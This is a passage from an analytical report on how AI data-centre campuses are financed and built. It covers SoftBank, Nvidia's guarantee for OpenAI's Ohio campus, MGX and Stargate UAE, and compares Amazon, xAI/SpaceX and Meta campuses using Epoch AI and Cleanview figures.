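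Shares in OpenAI are harder to borrow against than listed shares because a lender could not sell them quickly and their value is set by OpenAI's latest funding round, not a daily market price. A loan against them also concentrates SoftBank's risk, since the money it raises for a landlord would depend on the valuation of OpenAI, the landlord's main tenant.

SoftBank has put almost $65 billion into OpenAI, according to Lee's November 2026 Bloomberg report, *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said its loan-to-value ratio, meaning its debt as a share of its holdings' value, was 15.9% at the end of September. SoftBank tries to keep this ratio below 25%. If its debt stayed the same, its holdings could lose about 36% of their value before the ratio reached 25%, but a large part of those holdings is in AI companies whose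 values tend to fall together.

By mid-November SoftBank's shares had fallen about 60% since June, and the cost of insuring its debt against default had reached its highest level in years. OpenAI was seeking $20 billion from investors, and Mint's *Masayoshi Son’s Anthropic regret* reports that SoftBank was likely to take part. Any cash SoftBank put into OpenAI shares would leave less for its buildings in Ohio.

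SoftBank has already recorded a $3.73 billion loss on power generation equipment for the campuses, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders* reports that SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of gas turbines, nearly 50% more than it needed, and had paid suppliers about $9.5 billion in advance. About $2.9 billion of the loss was advances that SoftBank could not recover, and about $880 million came from changing and settling contracts. SoftBank expects to recover part of the remaining advances through its planned projects and later equipment purchases.

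Over-ordering probably contributed more to the loss than the midterm elections, which Bloomberg connects with it. Democrats who campaigned against data centres did well in the elections, but those were in November, and the loss belongs to the quarter that ended in September. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy research firm Noreva, told TechCrunch that developers practically had to overbook if they wanted turbines early. The loss therefore doesn't mean SoftBank is abandoning Ohio. But Goto has announced a thorough review of how the company buys such equipment, and the campus needs the gas plant for all but its first 800 megawatts.

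### Whether the guarantee makes the campus financeable

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Nvidia's support was meant to make the project easier and cheaper to finance. In theory, it should do both. In 2025 OpenAI could not borrow for a single campus of about a gigawatt on terms it would accept, and in Ohio it wants eight times as much IT power from a landlord that has never opened a data centre. A lender that doubts both OpenAI and the landlord can still rely on Nvidia once a building is finished.

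For the other half of the campus, OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines. This also suggests that SB Energy did not expect banks to lend on OpenAI's promise alone.

A guarantee also lowers the interest rate. The rates on the two blocks of Anthropic's chip debt differ by 2.75 percentage points, and a guarantee would save at most that much. At that limit, annual interest on nine loans of $9 billion each would fall by $2.2 billion. OpenAI presumably gets part of this saving through lower rent, and Nvidia gets its return through chip sales and shares.

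The guarantee is less useful for getting the campus built, because construction lenders lend before it applies. They usually expect a longer-term lender to refinance their loan once the building is finished. Nvidia's guarantee makes that refinancing much more likely, so it helps them indirectly. But they still take the risk that the gas plant, the permits or the transmission lines never arrive. Somebody else would have to guarantee completion, and SoftBank is the obvious candidate.

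It is too early to say that Nvidia has made it possible to finance the campus. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year that begins on 31 January 2028. Until banks commit tens of billions of dollars to buildings in Ohio, the evidence for this is mostly the deal's structure and the expectations of people who worked on it.

### A supplier that insures demand for its own chips

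Critics call deals like this one circular. Nvidia invests in OpenAI and in SB Energy, SB Energy builds data centres for OpenAI, and OpenAI fills them with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy, which has agreed to become its customer. Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) treats the campus as a test of whether AI companies can earn enough from outside customers to justify such spending.

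Fairly little cash circulates among these companies. Nvidia's $3 billion for SB Energy is less than 3% of the $105 billion cap on its guarantee, and lenders outside the group would supply most of the money for the buildings. Nvidia is also working with six large financial institutions to bring in more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. The guarantee is a more serious problem than the shares because Nvidia would have to pay when OpenAI was in trouble, and demand for Nvidia's chips would probably be weak then too.

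How much the guarantees could hurt Nvidia depends on its profit from selling equipment to the project. The Wall Street Journal's sources expected it to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips for the first phase. At Epoch AI's typical costs, one full set of computing equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $110 billion, so the Journal's figure probably assumes more expensive future chips or several replacements over 20 years. If Nvidia sold $110 billion of equipment and kept half as profit, it would make $55 billion. In the example with nine buildings, it would still be $28 billion ahead after paying $27 billion on the guarantees, but $8 billion behind after paying $63 billion.

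This calculation makes the guarantee look better for Nvidia than it is, for two reasons. It counts every chip as an extra sale, but when chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold many of them to other buyers without a guarantee. It also assumes that OpenAI has paid for the chips, but Nvidia has discussed financing OpenAI's purchases, and in July the reported sum was $350 billion. If Nvidia lends OpenAI the money, a default would cost Nvidia the unpaid loans as well as the guarantee payments.

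Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the deal, argued that other customers could take over the space if OpenAI leaves. According to The State of AI, his reasoning was that Nvidia's chips suit many kinds of customer, including cloud companies, other labs and ordinary businesses. Microsoft's quick move into the Abilene expansion gives this some support, but that site has less than a sixth of the IT power that Nvidia has guaranteed in Ohio, and OpenAI left it during a shortage. The State of AI calls each step in Huang's argument plausible but points out that the whole deal depends on it.

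Nvidia also has a more ordinary commercial motive, which is to keep rival chips out. Its reported deposit at Abilene served the same purpose, but the Ohio guarantee secures a much larger site, possibly for two decades. A supplier that backs a customer's building in exchange for exclusive sales can price the risk, and Nvidia knows more about future demand for chips than any bank does, though it also has more reason to be optimistic. Lenders who rely on Nvidia's guarantee are counting on its ability to pay, so they have less reason to judge for themselves whether the campus is needed.

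OpenAI plans to pay the rent from its growing revenue and from money it raises from investors. On 4 December 2026, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) cited a report that the company had apparently missed its revenue targets, largely because its newest model had started slowly. One weak period is little evidence of whether OpenAI can pay a lease that runs into the 2050s, but SB Energy has to persuade lenders before 2028, and they will look at OpenAI's results from these years.

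## Abu Dhabi's money: MGX, Stargate UAE and the AI Infrastructure Partnership

MGX, the fourth funder named in January 2025, has no known role at any of the American campuses described so far. It has invested in AI mainly by buying shares in OpenAI and its competitors and by joining a consortium that bought an existing data centre company. G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found MGX, is building a campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

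### Who controls MGX

Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024, with G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala as partners. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The National's *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (2026). Tahnoon, the UAE president's brother, also controls G42, so he oversees both MGX, which invests in American AI, and a company that needs American chips.

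MGX raised its first fund with outside investors in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). The fund closed at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its whole portfolio into American projects (The National, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*).

There is no known evidence that MGX paid any of its reported share of the joint venture's equity. As a private firm, it doesn't publish accounts the way SoftBank does, so a payment could have gone unnoticed. But MGX tends to publicise its large investments. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, a November 2026 survey of MGX's AI holdings, covers labs, drug discovery and data centres in two countries, but not Stargate LLC. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report on the October meeting by the Emirati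 state news agency WAM, doesn't mention the joint venture either. Stargate LLC developed no data centres, so it probably never asked for the money.

MGX invested in OpenAI itself in 2025 and co-led its $122 billion funding round in March 2026. OpenAI can spend that money on computing, so MGX may have helped pay for the Stargate programme as a shareholder in the tenant.

### A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi

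Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster near the city of Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which was to hold up to 5 gigawatts on 26 square kilometres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that people often confuse the two.

The confusion affects the price. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the project would cost more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in the spring of 2025. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies this figure to a 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which would make it $6 billion per gigawatt, a fifth of what Epoch AI considers typical. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives $30 billion for the 1-gigawatt cluster alone, which is much more plausible.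 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) puts the cost at $37.9 billion for 1 gigawatt of IT power. If the minister's figure is for 1 gigawatt of facility power, both estimates match Epoch AI's typical costs.

G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers develops and owns the buildings. Under the partners' plan, OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster and Nvidia supplies the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, though Oracle may buy some of them. If G42 owns both the buildings and the chips, it combines the roles that Crusoe's property venture and Oracle have at Abilene, and Emirati owners and their lenders carry most of the risk. OpenAI and Oracle have not announced any equity in the project.

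Khazna also has more experience than SB Energy. It runs 30 data centres, but it operates only about 300 megawatts in the UAE, so the new cluster is more than three times its operating capacity there.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle in the UAE than in Ohio, because Emirati state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. At full load, one gigawatt of data centres would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025. Two of the state-backed companies, Taqa and Ewec, have already financed a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra for data centres, and a large solar and battery project should supply another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

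### The first 200 megawatts

The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, but there is no good evidence that they were running by the start of December. Epoch AI still described the site as under construction on 23 November.

Work on the buildings had gone quickly. In February the contractor, ALEC, said that it had erected the structures and was well into the mechanical and electrical work (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In August Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, told the Khaleej Times that his company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside. He expected to hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Epoch AI's satellite record from about the same time shows two partly built buildings, no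 clear sign of a third, and no operating IT power.

These accounts are compatible because Jasmin was describing buildings nearly ready for their tenant's equipment, and the tenant still has to install and test the chips before it can use them. Even if Khazna kept to its schedule, the handover might come in December and the first useful computing in 2027. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country. Those chips may have gone to other data centres.

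War has made it less certain that the rest of the campus will be built. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has also come under attack.

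In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Some of the centres might be underground and have air defences. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that it kept the details under review.

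The new plan would cost more, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It would also be less useful for large training runs. Five gigawatts in one place could in principle host a run several times larger than Abilene can. If the UAE spreads the same capacity across the country, OpenAI would have to train over long-distance links or use each site separately.

### Chips in return for investment

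American companies need a government licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE. According to Reuters, the UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology in return for promising to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

It is hard to tell whether the UAE has kept its promise to invest. MGX is not among the named owners at Abilene, Milam County or Pike County, though it could hold a share indirectly through someone else's fund. It has invested in American AI through OpenAI, OpenAI's rivals and Aligned. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE had committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over ten years, but that figure includes energy and manufacturing, so it shows little about Stargate. If Washington accepts any large investment in the United States as enough to secure the chips, the UAE need not put any money into OpenAI's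 data centres.

The bargain gives Abu Dhabi a reason to invest that a bank or pension fund doesn't have. Abu Dhabi might accept a lower return on an American data centre if the investment also helped G42 get chips. That would make Emirati money cheaper than other capital but less dependable, because a change in American export policy could remove part of the reason for investing.

Licences may limit Stargate UAE more than money does. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The first two buildings at Abilene hold about that many and have 206 megawatts of IT power, so one year's allowance would roughly fill the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

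Filling the whole gigawatt is harder. Epoch AI projects 2.02 million H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028. Two years' allowance, or 200,000 chips, would reach that number only if each chip had the computing power of ten H100s, about four times that of each chip at Abilene. Newer generations should provide much of this increase, but G42 would have to buy them as soon as they came out, or get a larger allowance.

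### A consortium that bought finished data centres

MGX also belongs to a consortium with a very different design, an infrastructure fund announced in September 2024. Its partners in the fund were Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which BlackRock owns. Nvidia and xAI joined later. The fund, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), aims to raise $30 billion in equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt. If it invested the full $100 billion, 70% would be debt, compared with 63% at Abilene and the 90% that Stargate's partners discussed in February 2025.

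In October 2025 AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company with 51 campuses in North and South America. They completed the purchase on 21 July 2026, according to their statement in WAM's *AIP, MGX, BlackRock's GIP close $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centres* (2026). The price of about $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debt, so the sellers received less than that for their shares. The buyers did not announce how they divided the cost. MGX took part both directly and through AIP.

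AIP took only about nine months to complete a deal nearly as large as the $45 billion of equity reported for Stargate's first $100 billion phase. Its task was much easier because Aligned already had buildings, tenants and income that a lender could examine, while Stargate LLC had none of these.

The purchase also added no computing capacity. The sellers, mainly funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, got most of the benefit of the $40 billion. The buyers' new money for construction is the further $5 billion they committed to Aligned's growth. If that $5 billion were equity covering 30% of the spending and lenders supplied the rest, Aligned could spend $16.7 billion. At Abilene's cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, that would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts of data centres, excluding chips.

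Aligned's capacity of "more than 6.4" gigawatts includes planned data centres. Much of it is probably still unbuilt, because buildings for 6.4 gigawatts would cost $80 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt, twice what the consortium paid for the company.

### One tenant or many

Aligned builds and operates data centres for large cloud companies, according to CNA's *BlackRock-backed group commits $5 billion for Aligned Data Centers after completing acquisition*, so its owners don't depend on one lab. The invented $10 billion campus shows why investors like this. Its single tenant paid $1.6 billion a year, of which $0.2 billion went on running costs and $1.1 billion to the lenders. If that tenant went bankrupt, all the rent would stop. If eight tenants each paid $0.2 billion instead and one stopped paying, the lenders would still get everything they were owed and the shareholders would get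 $0.1 billion. If two stopped, the lenders would be $0.1 billion short.

Having many tenants protects a landlord less if they all depend on the same business. A cloud company that rents from Aligned may in turn rent to OpenAI or Anthropic, and a slump in AI would hurt all of them at once. Still, companies such as Microsoft have other income to pay their rent with, while OpenAI has much less.

Labs can't count on this capacity, because nobody has promised it to them. The consortium's statement mentions no space reserved for any lab, including xAI, which is a member of AIP. Aligned's campuses are also fairly small, averaging about 125 megawatts each (6.4 gigawatts across 51 campuses), compared with 824 megawatts of IT power at Abilene, though some may be much larger than the average.

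A fund as large as AIP could build a one-gigawatt campus for a single lab and still spread its risk. At Abilene's cost, the buildings would take $12.5 billion of the $100 billion AIP hopes to invest. But OpenAI's lease in Ohio is for about 10 gigawatts of facility power, and buildings on that scale would cost $125 billion. A fund that limits its exposure to any one tenant cannot take on such a project alone. SoftBank and Oracle can because they are willing to let much of their future depend on OpenAI.

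Some arrangements fall between the two. In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the French lab Mistral. Their venture, Campus AI, would give Mistral priority access, according to Gulf News. It could presumably rent any space Mistral doesn't need to other customers. G42 may be doing something similar in Abu Dhabi. In October 2025 it was building for OpenAI and was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

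### Backing several labs at once

MGX spreads its money among labs too. In the first five months of 2026 it took part in four funding rounds for three competitors:

| Month | Lab | MGX's role | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | Participant | $20 billion |
| February | Anthropic | Co-leader | $30 billion |
| March | OpenAI | Co-leader | $122 billion |
| May | Anthropic | Participant | $65 billion |
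| Total | | | $237 billion |

The last column covers all investors, and MGX's own part was much smaller. The $49 billion MGX raised for its entire fund would have covered only about a fifth of the total, and the fund also has to pay for chips and data centres. SoftBank alone has put almost $65 billion into OpenAI.

MGX can be listed as a backer of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but adding all of its money to each lab's total would count the same dollars three times. MGX also doesn't need any one of the three to win, so it has little reason to stake most of its money on a training run that would put one ahead of the others. SoftBank, by contrast, has a great deal to lose if OpenAI falls behind.

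Spreading the money across several labs could still increase the total available to them. Outside investors may be more willing to trust MGX with $49 billion because it isn't betting on one lab. Gains from one lab can also help pay for the next investment. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price. But the shares fell about 8.5% the next day, and MGX can only spend the gain if it sells. In October its board had discussed selling some holdings to return cash to investors, and that cash would not go to the other labs.

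OpenAI may still get more money from Abu Dhabi. In October, Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues reported in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* that MGX and other Emirati funds were discussing a combined investment of up to $10 billion. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were still in talks in early November.

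OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly costs about $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts. At that price, $10 billion would pay for three quarters of a gigawatt for one year. If the funds instead invested $10 billion in buildings and borrowed in the same proportion as at Abilene, they would finance about 2.1 gigawatts of facility power, excluding the chips.

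## Large campuses paid for in other ways

OpenAI spread the cost of its campuses over many firms, and whether it gained by doing so depends partly on how its rivals paid for theirs. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic's models. xAI leases many of the chips at Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, from an investment fund. Meta leases Hyperion, in Louisiana, from a company owned mostly by Blue Owl's funds. Only the Indiana campus seems to have a single company paying for everything.

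### Amazon's campus in Indiana

The campus near New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's computing programme for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. There is no known outside owner, project loan or guarantee, so Amazon probably pays for the buildings and chips from its general funds. Amazon is also a shareholder in Anthropic and had invested $8 billion in it by the time Sherwood News described the campus.

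If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon would lose income and much of the value of its Anthropic shares, but it could offer the computing capacity to its other cloud customers. Amazon did not have to persuade a bank that Anthropic was a safe tenant. The campus runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chip, so Amazon avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but Anthropic had to make its models work on that chip.

Amazon opened the campus in stages. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) calls it "fully operational" in October 2025, but only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running. That month the head of Amazon's cloud business said there were about 500,000 chips in Indiana. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic's models were running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states,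 so roughly half were outside Indiana.

Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres and their power supply, credits Amazon's New Carlisle campus with reaching a gigawatt before OpenAI did. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates this to March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had only 910 megawatts of IT power that month, which is about 1,090 megawatts of facility power using its usual multiplier of 1.2 for Amazon. The two agree if Cleanview means facility power. By IT power, New Carlisle passed a gigawatt only around 19 October 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the campus's 18 finished buildings opened.

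Cleanview says New Carlisle had five times Stargate's capacity in March. By Epoch AI's figures, the campus had 4.4 times Abilene's IT power but only 2.7 times its computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

### Colossus 2 and the fund that buys its chips

Colossus 2 now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026. A fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, buys some of the chips and leases them to SpaceX. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share listing, discloses three such leases, with total payments of $20.2 billion over their lives. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* dates them to October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

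The terms of one purchase are public. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that arranged the debt, announced in January that Valor's fund was spending $5.4 billion on Nvidia chips and other equipment for xAI's second data centre. The fund works through a company set up for this purchase:

1. Lenders led by Apollo provide $3.5 billion at 7.375% interest, and Valor's investors provide $1.9 billion in equity.
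2. The company buys the chips and leases them to xAI for five years. The lease is "triple net", which means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and upkeep on top of the rent.
3. The rent repays the lenders, and what is left goes to Valor's investors.

SpaceX, xAI's new parent, guarantees the rent on these chips, as Broadcom does for Anthropic's. According to Apollo's summary of the loan, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, this guarantee helps support an investment-grade rating. Nvidia also invested in Valor's fund, according to tedmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*, so it helped pay for purchases of its own chips.

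The rent alone would leave Valor's investors a small profit. If this purchase belongs to the second lease, as the dates suggest, xAI will pay $6.6 billion for equipment that cost $5.4 billion. Repaying the loan in equal yearly instalments would cost about $4.3 billion, including $0.8 billion in interest. That would leave $2.3 billion for investors who put in $1.9 billion, a gain of $0.4 billion over five years. Most of their profit may have to come from reselling the chips, if the lease lets the fund keep them. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, the equipment would still be worth about $1 billion.

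The leases probably cover most of the campus. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 have about 110,000 chips each. If a $5.4 billion purchase covered one cluster, the price would be about $49,000 per chip, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. Three purchases of this size would supply about 330,000 of the 440,000 or more chips that SpaceX had planned there by the summer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the chips, but it does not own the leased ones.

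Outside money also helps pay for the power supply. Much of the power comes from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators provisionally allowed xAI to run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit. Some of the turbines come through a joint venture in which the supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, holds 50.1% and xAI holds 49.9%, according to The Decoder.

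xAI's competitor Anthropic also contributes, under an agreement to pay SpaceX up to $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* links the contract to the older Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 as well. At the full price, 16 months of payments would cover all three chip leases. But the contract has a 90-day exit, and SpaceX owes Valor the rent even if Anthropic leaves.

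SpaceX built the site quickly. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing, next to an existing building, to late February 2025 and the first 239 megawatts of IT power to October. Capacity reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June. SpaceX claims to have brought the first cluster online in 91 days, but it must be counting from a later point than the land clearing, which began nearly eight months before the cluster came online. Its claim to be the first company with a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" depends on combining Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

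### Hyperion: Meta as tenant and guarantor

Meta started the Hyperion campus on its own in December 2024 and brought in Blue Owl's funds in October 2025. According to Meta (2025), the funds hold 80% of a joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta holds 20%. Each is to pay its share of the cost of the buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections. The total is about $27 billion, with about $21.6 billion from the funds and $5.4 billion from Meta. Part of the funds' money comes from bonds sold to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors.

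At the start, the funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and half-built structures and took out about $3 billion. It also manages the construction and will be the only tenant. Meta owns the chips outside the joint venture. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole campus at $61.8 billion, so the chips and other computing equipment could cost Meta about $35 billion more.

Meta's leases run for four years, with options to extend, while such leases typically run for at least ten, according to Bisnow. A four-year lease would ordinarily be poor security for a campus that takes decades to pay off, so Meta added a capped, conditional residual value guarantee for the first 16 years.

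Meta's guarantee covers investors in Hyperion if Meta itself chooses to leave, while Nvidia's similar guarantee in Ohio applies if a tenant fails to pay. Hyperion's investors therefore rely on Meta's credit for both the rent and the guarantee, and Meta's real commitment is closer to 16 years than to four.

Thousands of people were already working on the Hyperion site when Blue Owl invested, so its money did not make the campus possible. The investment let Meta recover cash and keep 80% of the building cost for other uses. Two months later, Blue Owl reportedly declined to invest in Oracle's Michigan campus for OpenAI. This suggests that partners are most willing to finance the firms that need their money least.

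The campus is not yet operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power in January 2028. Two buildings had roofs and much of their cooling equipment by April 2026, so parts could open sooner. A Meta spokesperson told reporters only that the project should reach 2 gigawatts by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment from $10 billion to $50 billion and the campus's eventual size to 5 gigawatts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). The $50 billion can't include all the chips, because 5 gigawatts of facility power would cost $150 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt. The local utility, Entergy, is to supply the electricity and has expanded its plans for the campus from three gas plants to ten, with a combined capacity of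 7.5 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) calculates that the ten plants would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30%.

### The four campuses on one measure

Epoch AI estimates IT power for all four campuses, which makes it possible to compare them on the same dates:

| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Hyperion | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the buildings | Amazon | SpaceX | Blue Owl's funds, bondholders, Meta | Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds, Primary Digital, banks |
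| Chip owner | Amazon | Valor's fund and SpaceX | Meta | Oracle |
| Power supply | Grid | Mainly gas turbines nearby | Grid, with new gas plants | Grid and gas turbines on site |
| Land clearing began | February 2024 | February 2025 | December 2024 | May 2024 |
| IT power, 31 December 2025 | 626 MW | 239 MW | 0 | 206 MW |
| IT power, 15 April 2026 | 910 MW | 490 MW | 0 | 206 MW |
| IT power, 30 June 2026 | 910 MW | 946 MW | 0 | 412 MW |
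| IT power, 6 November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 946 MW | 0 | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents, 6 November 2026 | 818,000 | 1,112,000 | 0 | 1,019,000 |
| Months from land clearing to about 400 MW or more | 16 | 13 | about 36 (projected) | 24 |
| Months from land clearing to over 800 MW | 25 | 16 | about 36 (projected) | 29 |

The November ranking comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which makes it the largest campus on both measures. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of campuses this close in size is uncertain. The 824-megawatt estimate for Abilene also includes two buildings that Oracle has not confirmed as delivered.

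Abilene was far behind New Carlisle for most of the year, but by November it had a quarter more computing capacity while using a fifth less power. Computing capacity matters more for training than power ranking does. By Epoch AI's figures, however, Abilene has never been the largest campus by computing capacity. Epoch AI's timeline shows that New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus were each the largest at some point during 2026.

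### Cleanview's case against Stargate

Cleanview argues that Stargate's campuses are slower and more expensive than competitors' because their developers chose to build their own power plants. They did so because grid connections were slow to get. In Northern Virginia, for example, the wait had grown from two years to as many as seven. The most efficient gas turbines had waiting lists just as long, so Crusoe bought aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, for Abilene. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for Shackelford County, and the developers in New Mexico plan to use fuel cells. Cleanview counts 6.8 gigawatts of capacity from developers' own plants across the Stargate programme.

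Cleanview puts the cost of a typical "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips, at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. On speed, Cleanview compares Abilene with New Carlisle, which draws its power from the grid.

### Why Abilene took longer

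Abilene started well. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview has measured. The delays came afterwards. Crusoe's permits had the third and fourth buildings finished in March 2026, but Cleanview found them still offline in June. (This is further evidence that Epoch AI's date of late May is slightly early.)

The power plant does not seem to have caused this delay. Epoch AI found from satellite images that the plant appeared complete in March 2026, when only two buildings were operating. By late July the large substation also looked complete, but workers were still fitting out the last four buildings. The campus also has more grid power than Cleanview's account suggests. Its two substations can carry about 1.2 gigawatts, enough for the whole site, while Crusoe's first permit was for a 360-megawatt gas plant.

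Cooling looks like a more likely bottleneck. In January 2026 buildings 5 to 8 had few or no chillers, and building 6 still had none in March. New Carlisle needs no chillers because it cools its chips directly with outside air. Amazon could choose this simpler design because it also designs the chips.

The number of partners may also have slowed Abilene. Work on the last six buildings began about six months after the first two started going up, and the financing for the six closed only in May 2025. By then, Amazon had roofs on 11 buildings in Indiana. It had no lease to sign with an outside landlord and no lenders to wait for, so it could put up many buildings at once.

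Construction began at both campuses in September 2024, and New Carlisle passed 800 megawatts about seven months before Abilene. The six-month delay in starting six more buildings at Abilene is nearly as long as that gap. But the delay shows only that someone decided late to build them. OpenAI and Oracle may not have wanted six more buildings in 2024, and a single owner with the same doubts would also have waited.

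Gas power and partners do not seem to slow large campuses in general. Colossus 2 relies on gas turbines and money from Valor, Apollo and Nvidia, but it grew faster than New Carlisle. Hyperion gets its power from a utility and has only two owners, yet it will probably take the longest. SpaceX had an existing building for Colossus 2 and temporary permission for its turbines, while Meta started Hyperion on empty land. SpaceX also controlled its site from the start and brought in funders for the chips, so it didn't need their agreement to each new building.

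On-site power could still delay Stargate's later campuses. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply gas to the fuel cells in Doña Ana County. Cleanview warns that a dispute over federal permits could hold up the project for years. Abilene could fall back on its substations, but a campus that depends entirely on its own fuel supply doesn't have that option.

### Whether Abilene cost more

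Epoch AI's cost estimates for all four campuses come out at about its standard $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so they can't be used for this comparison. It has to use figures the owners have disclosed, which cover different things.

Cleanview's two figures may not even measure the same gigawatt. Abilene's buildings cost $15 billion for 0.82 gigawatts of IT power, or $18.2 billion per gigawatt. This is so close to Lochmiller's $19.2 billion that he was probably speaking of IT power. Per gigawatt of facility power, his figure would be about $13.5 billion. Cleanview does not say which measure its $9 billion to $11 billion uses, and the answer changes how much of the gap a power plant could explain:

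| If Cleanview's range is per gigawatt of | Crusoe's cost | Gap | Gas plant at the Ohio price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | $13.5 billion | $2.5 to $4.5 billion | $3.6 billion | Most or all |
| IT power | $19.2 billion | $8.2 to $10.2 billion | $5.1 billion | 50 to 62% |

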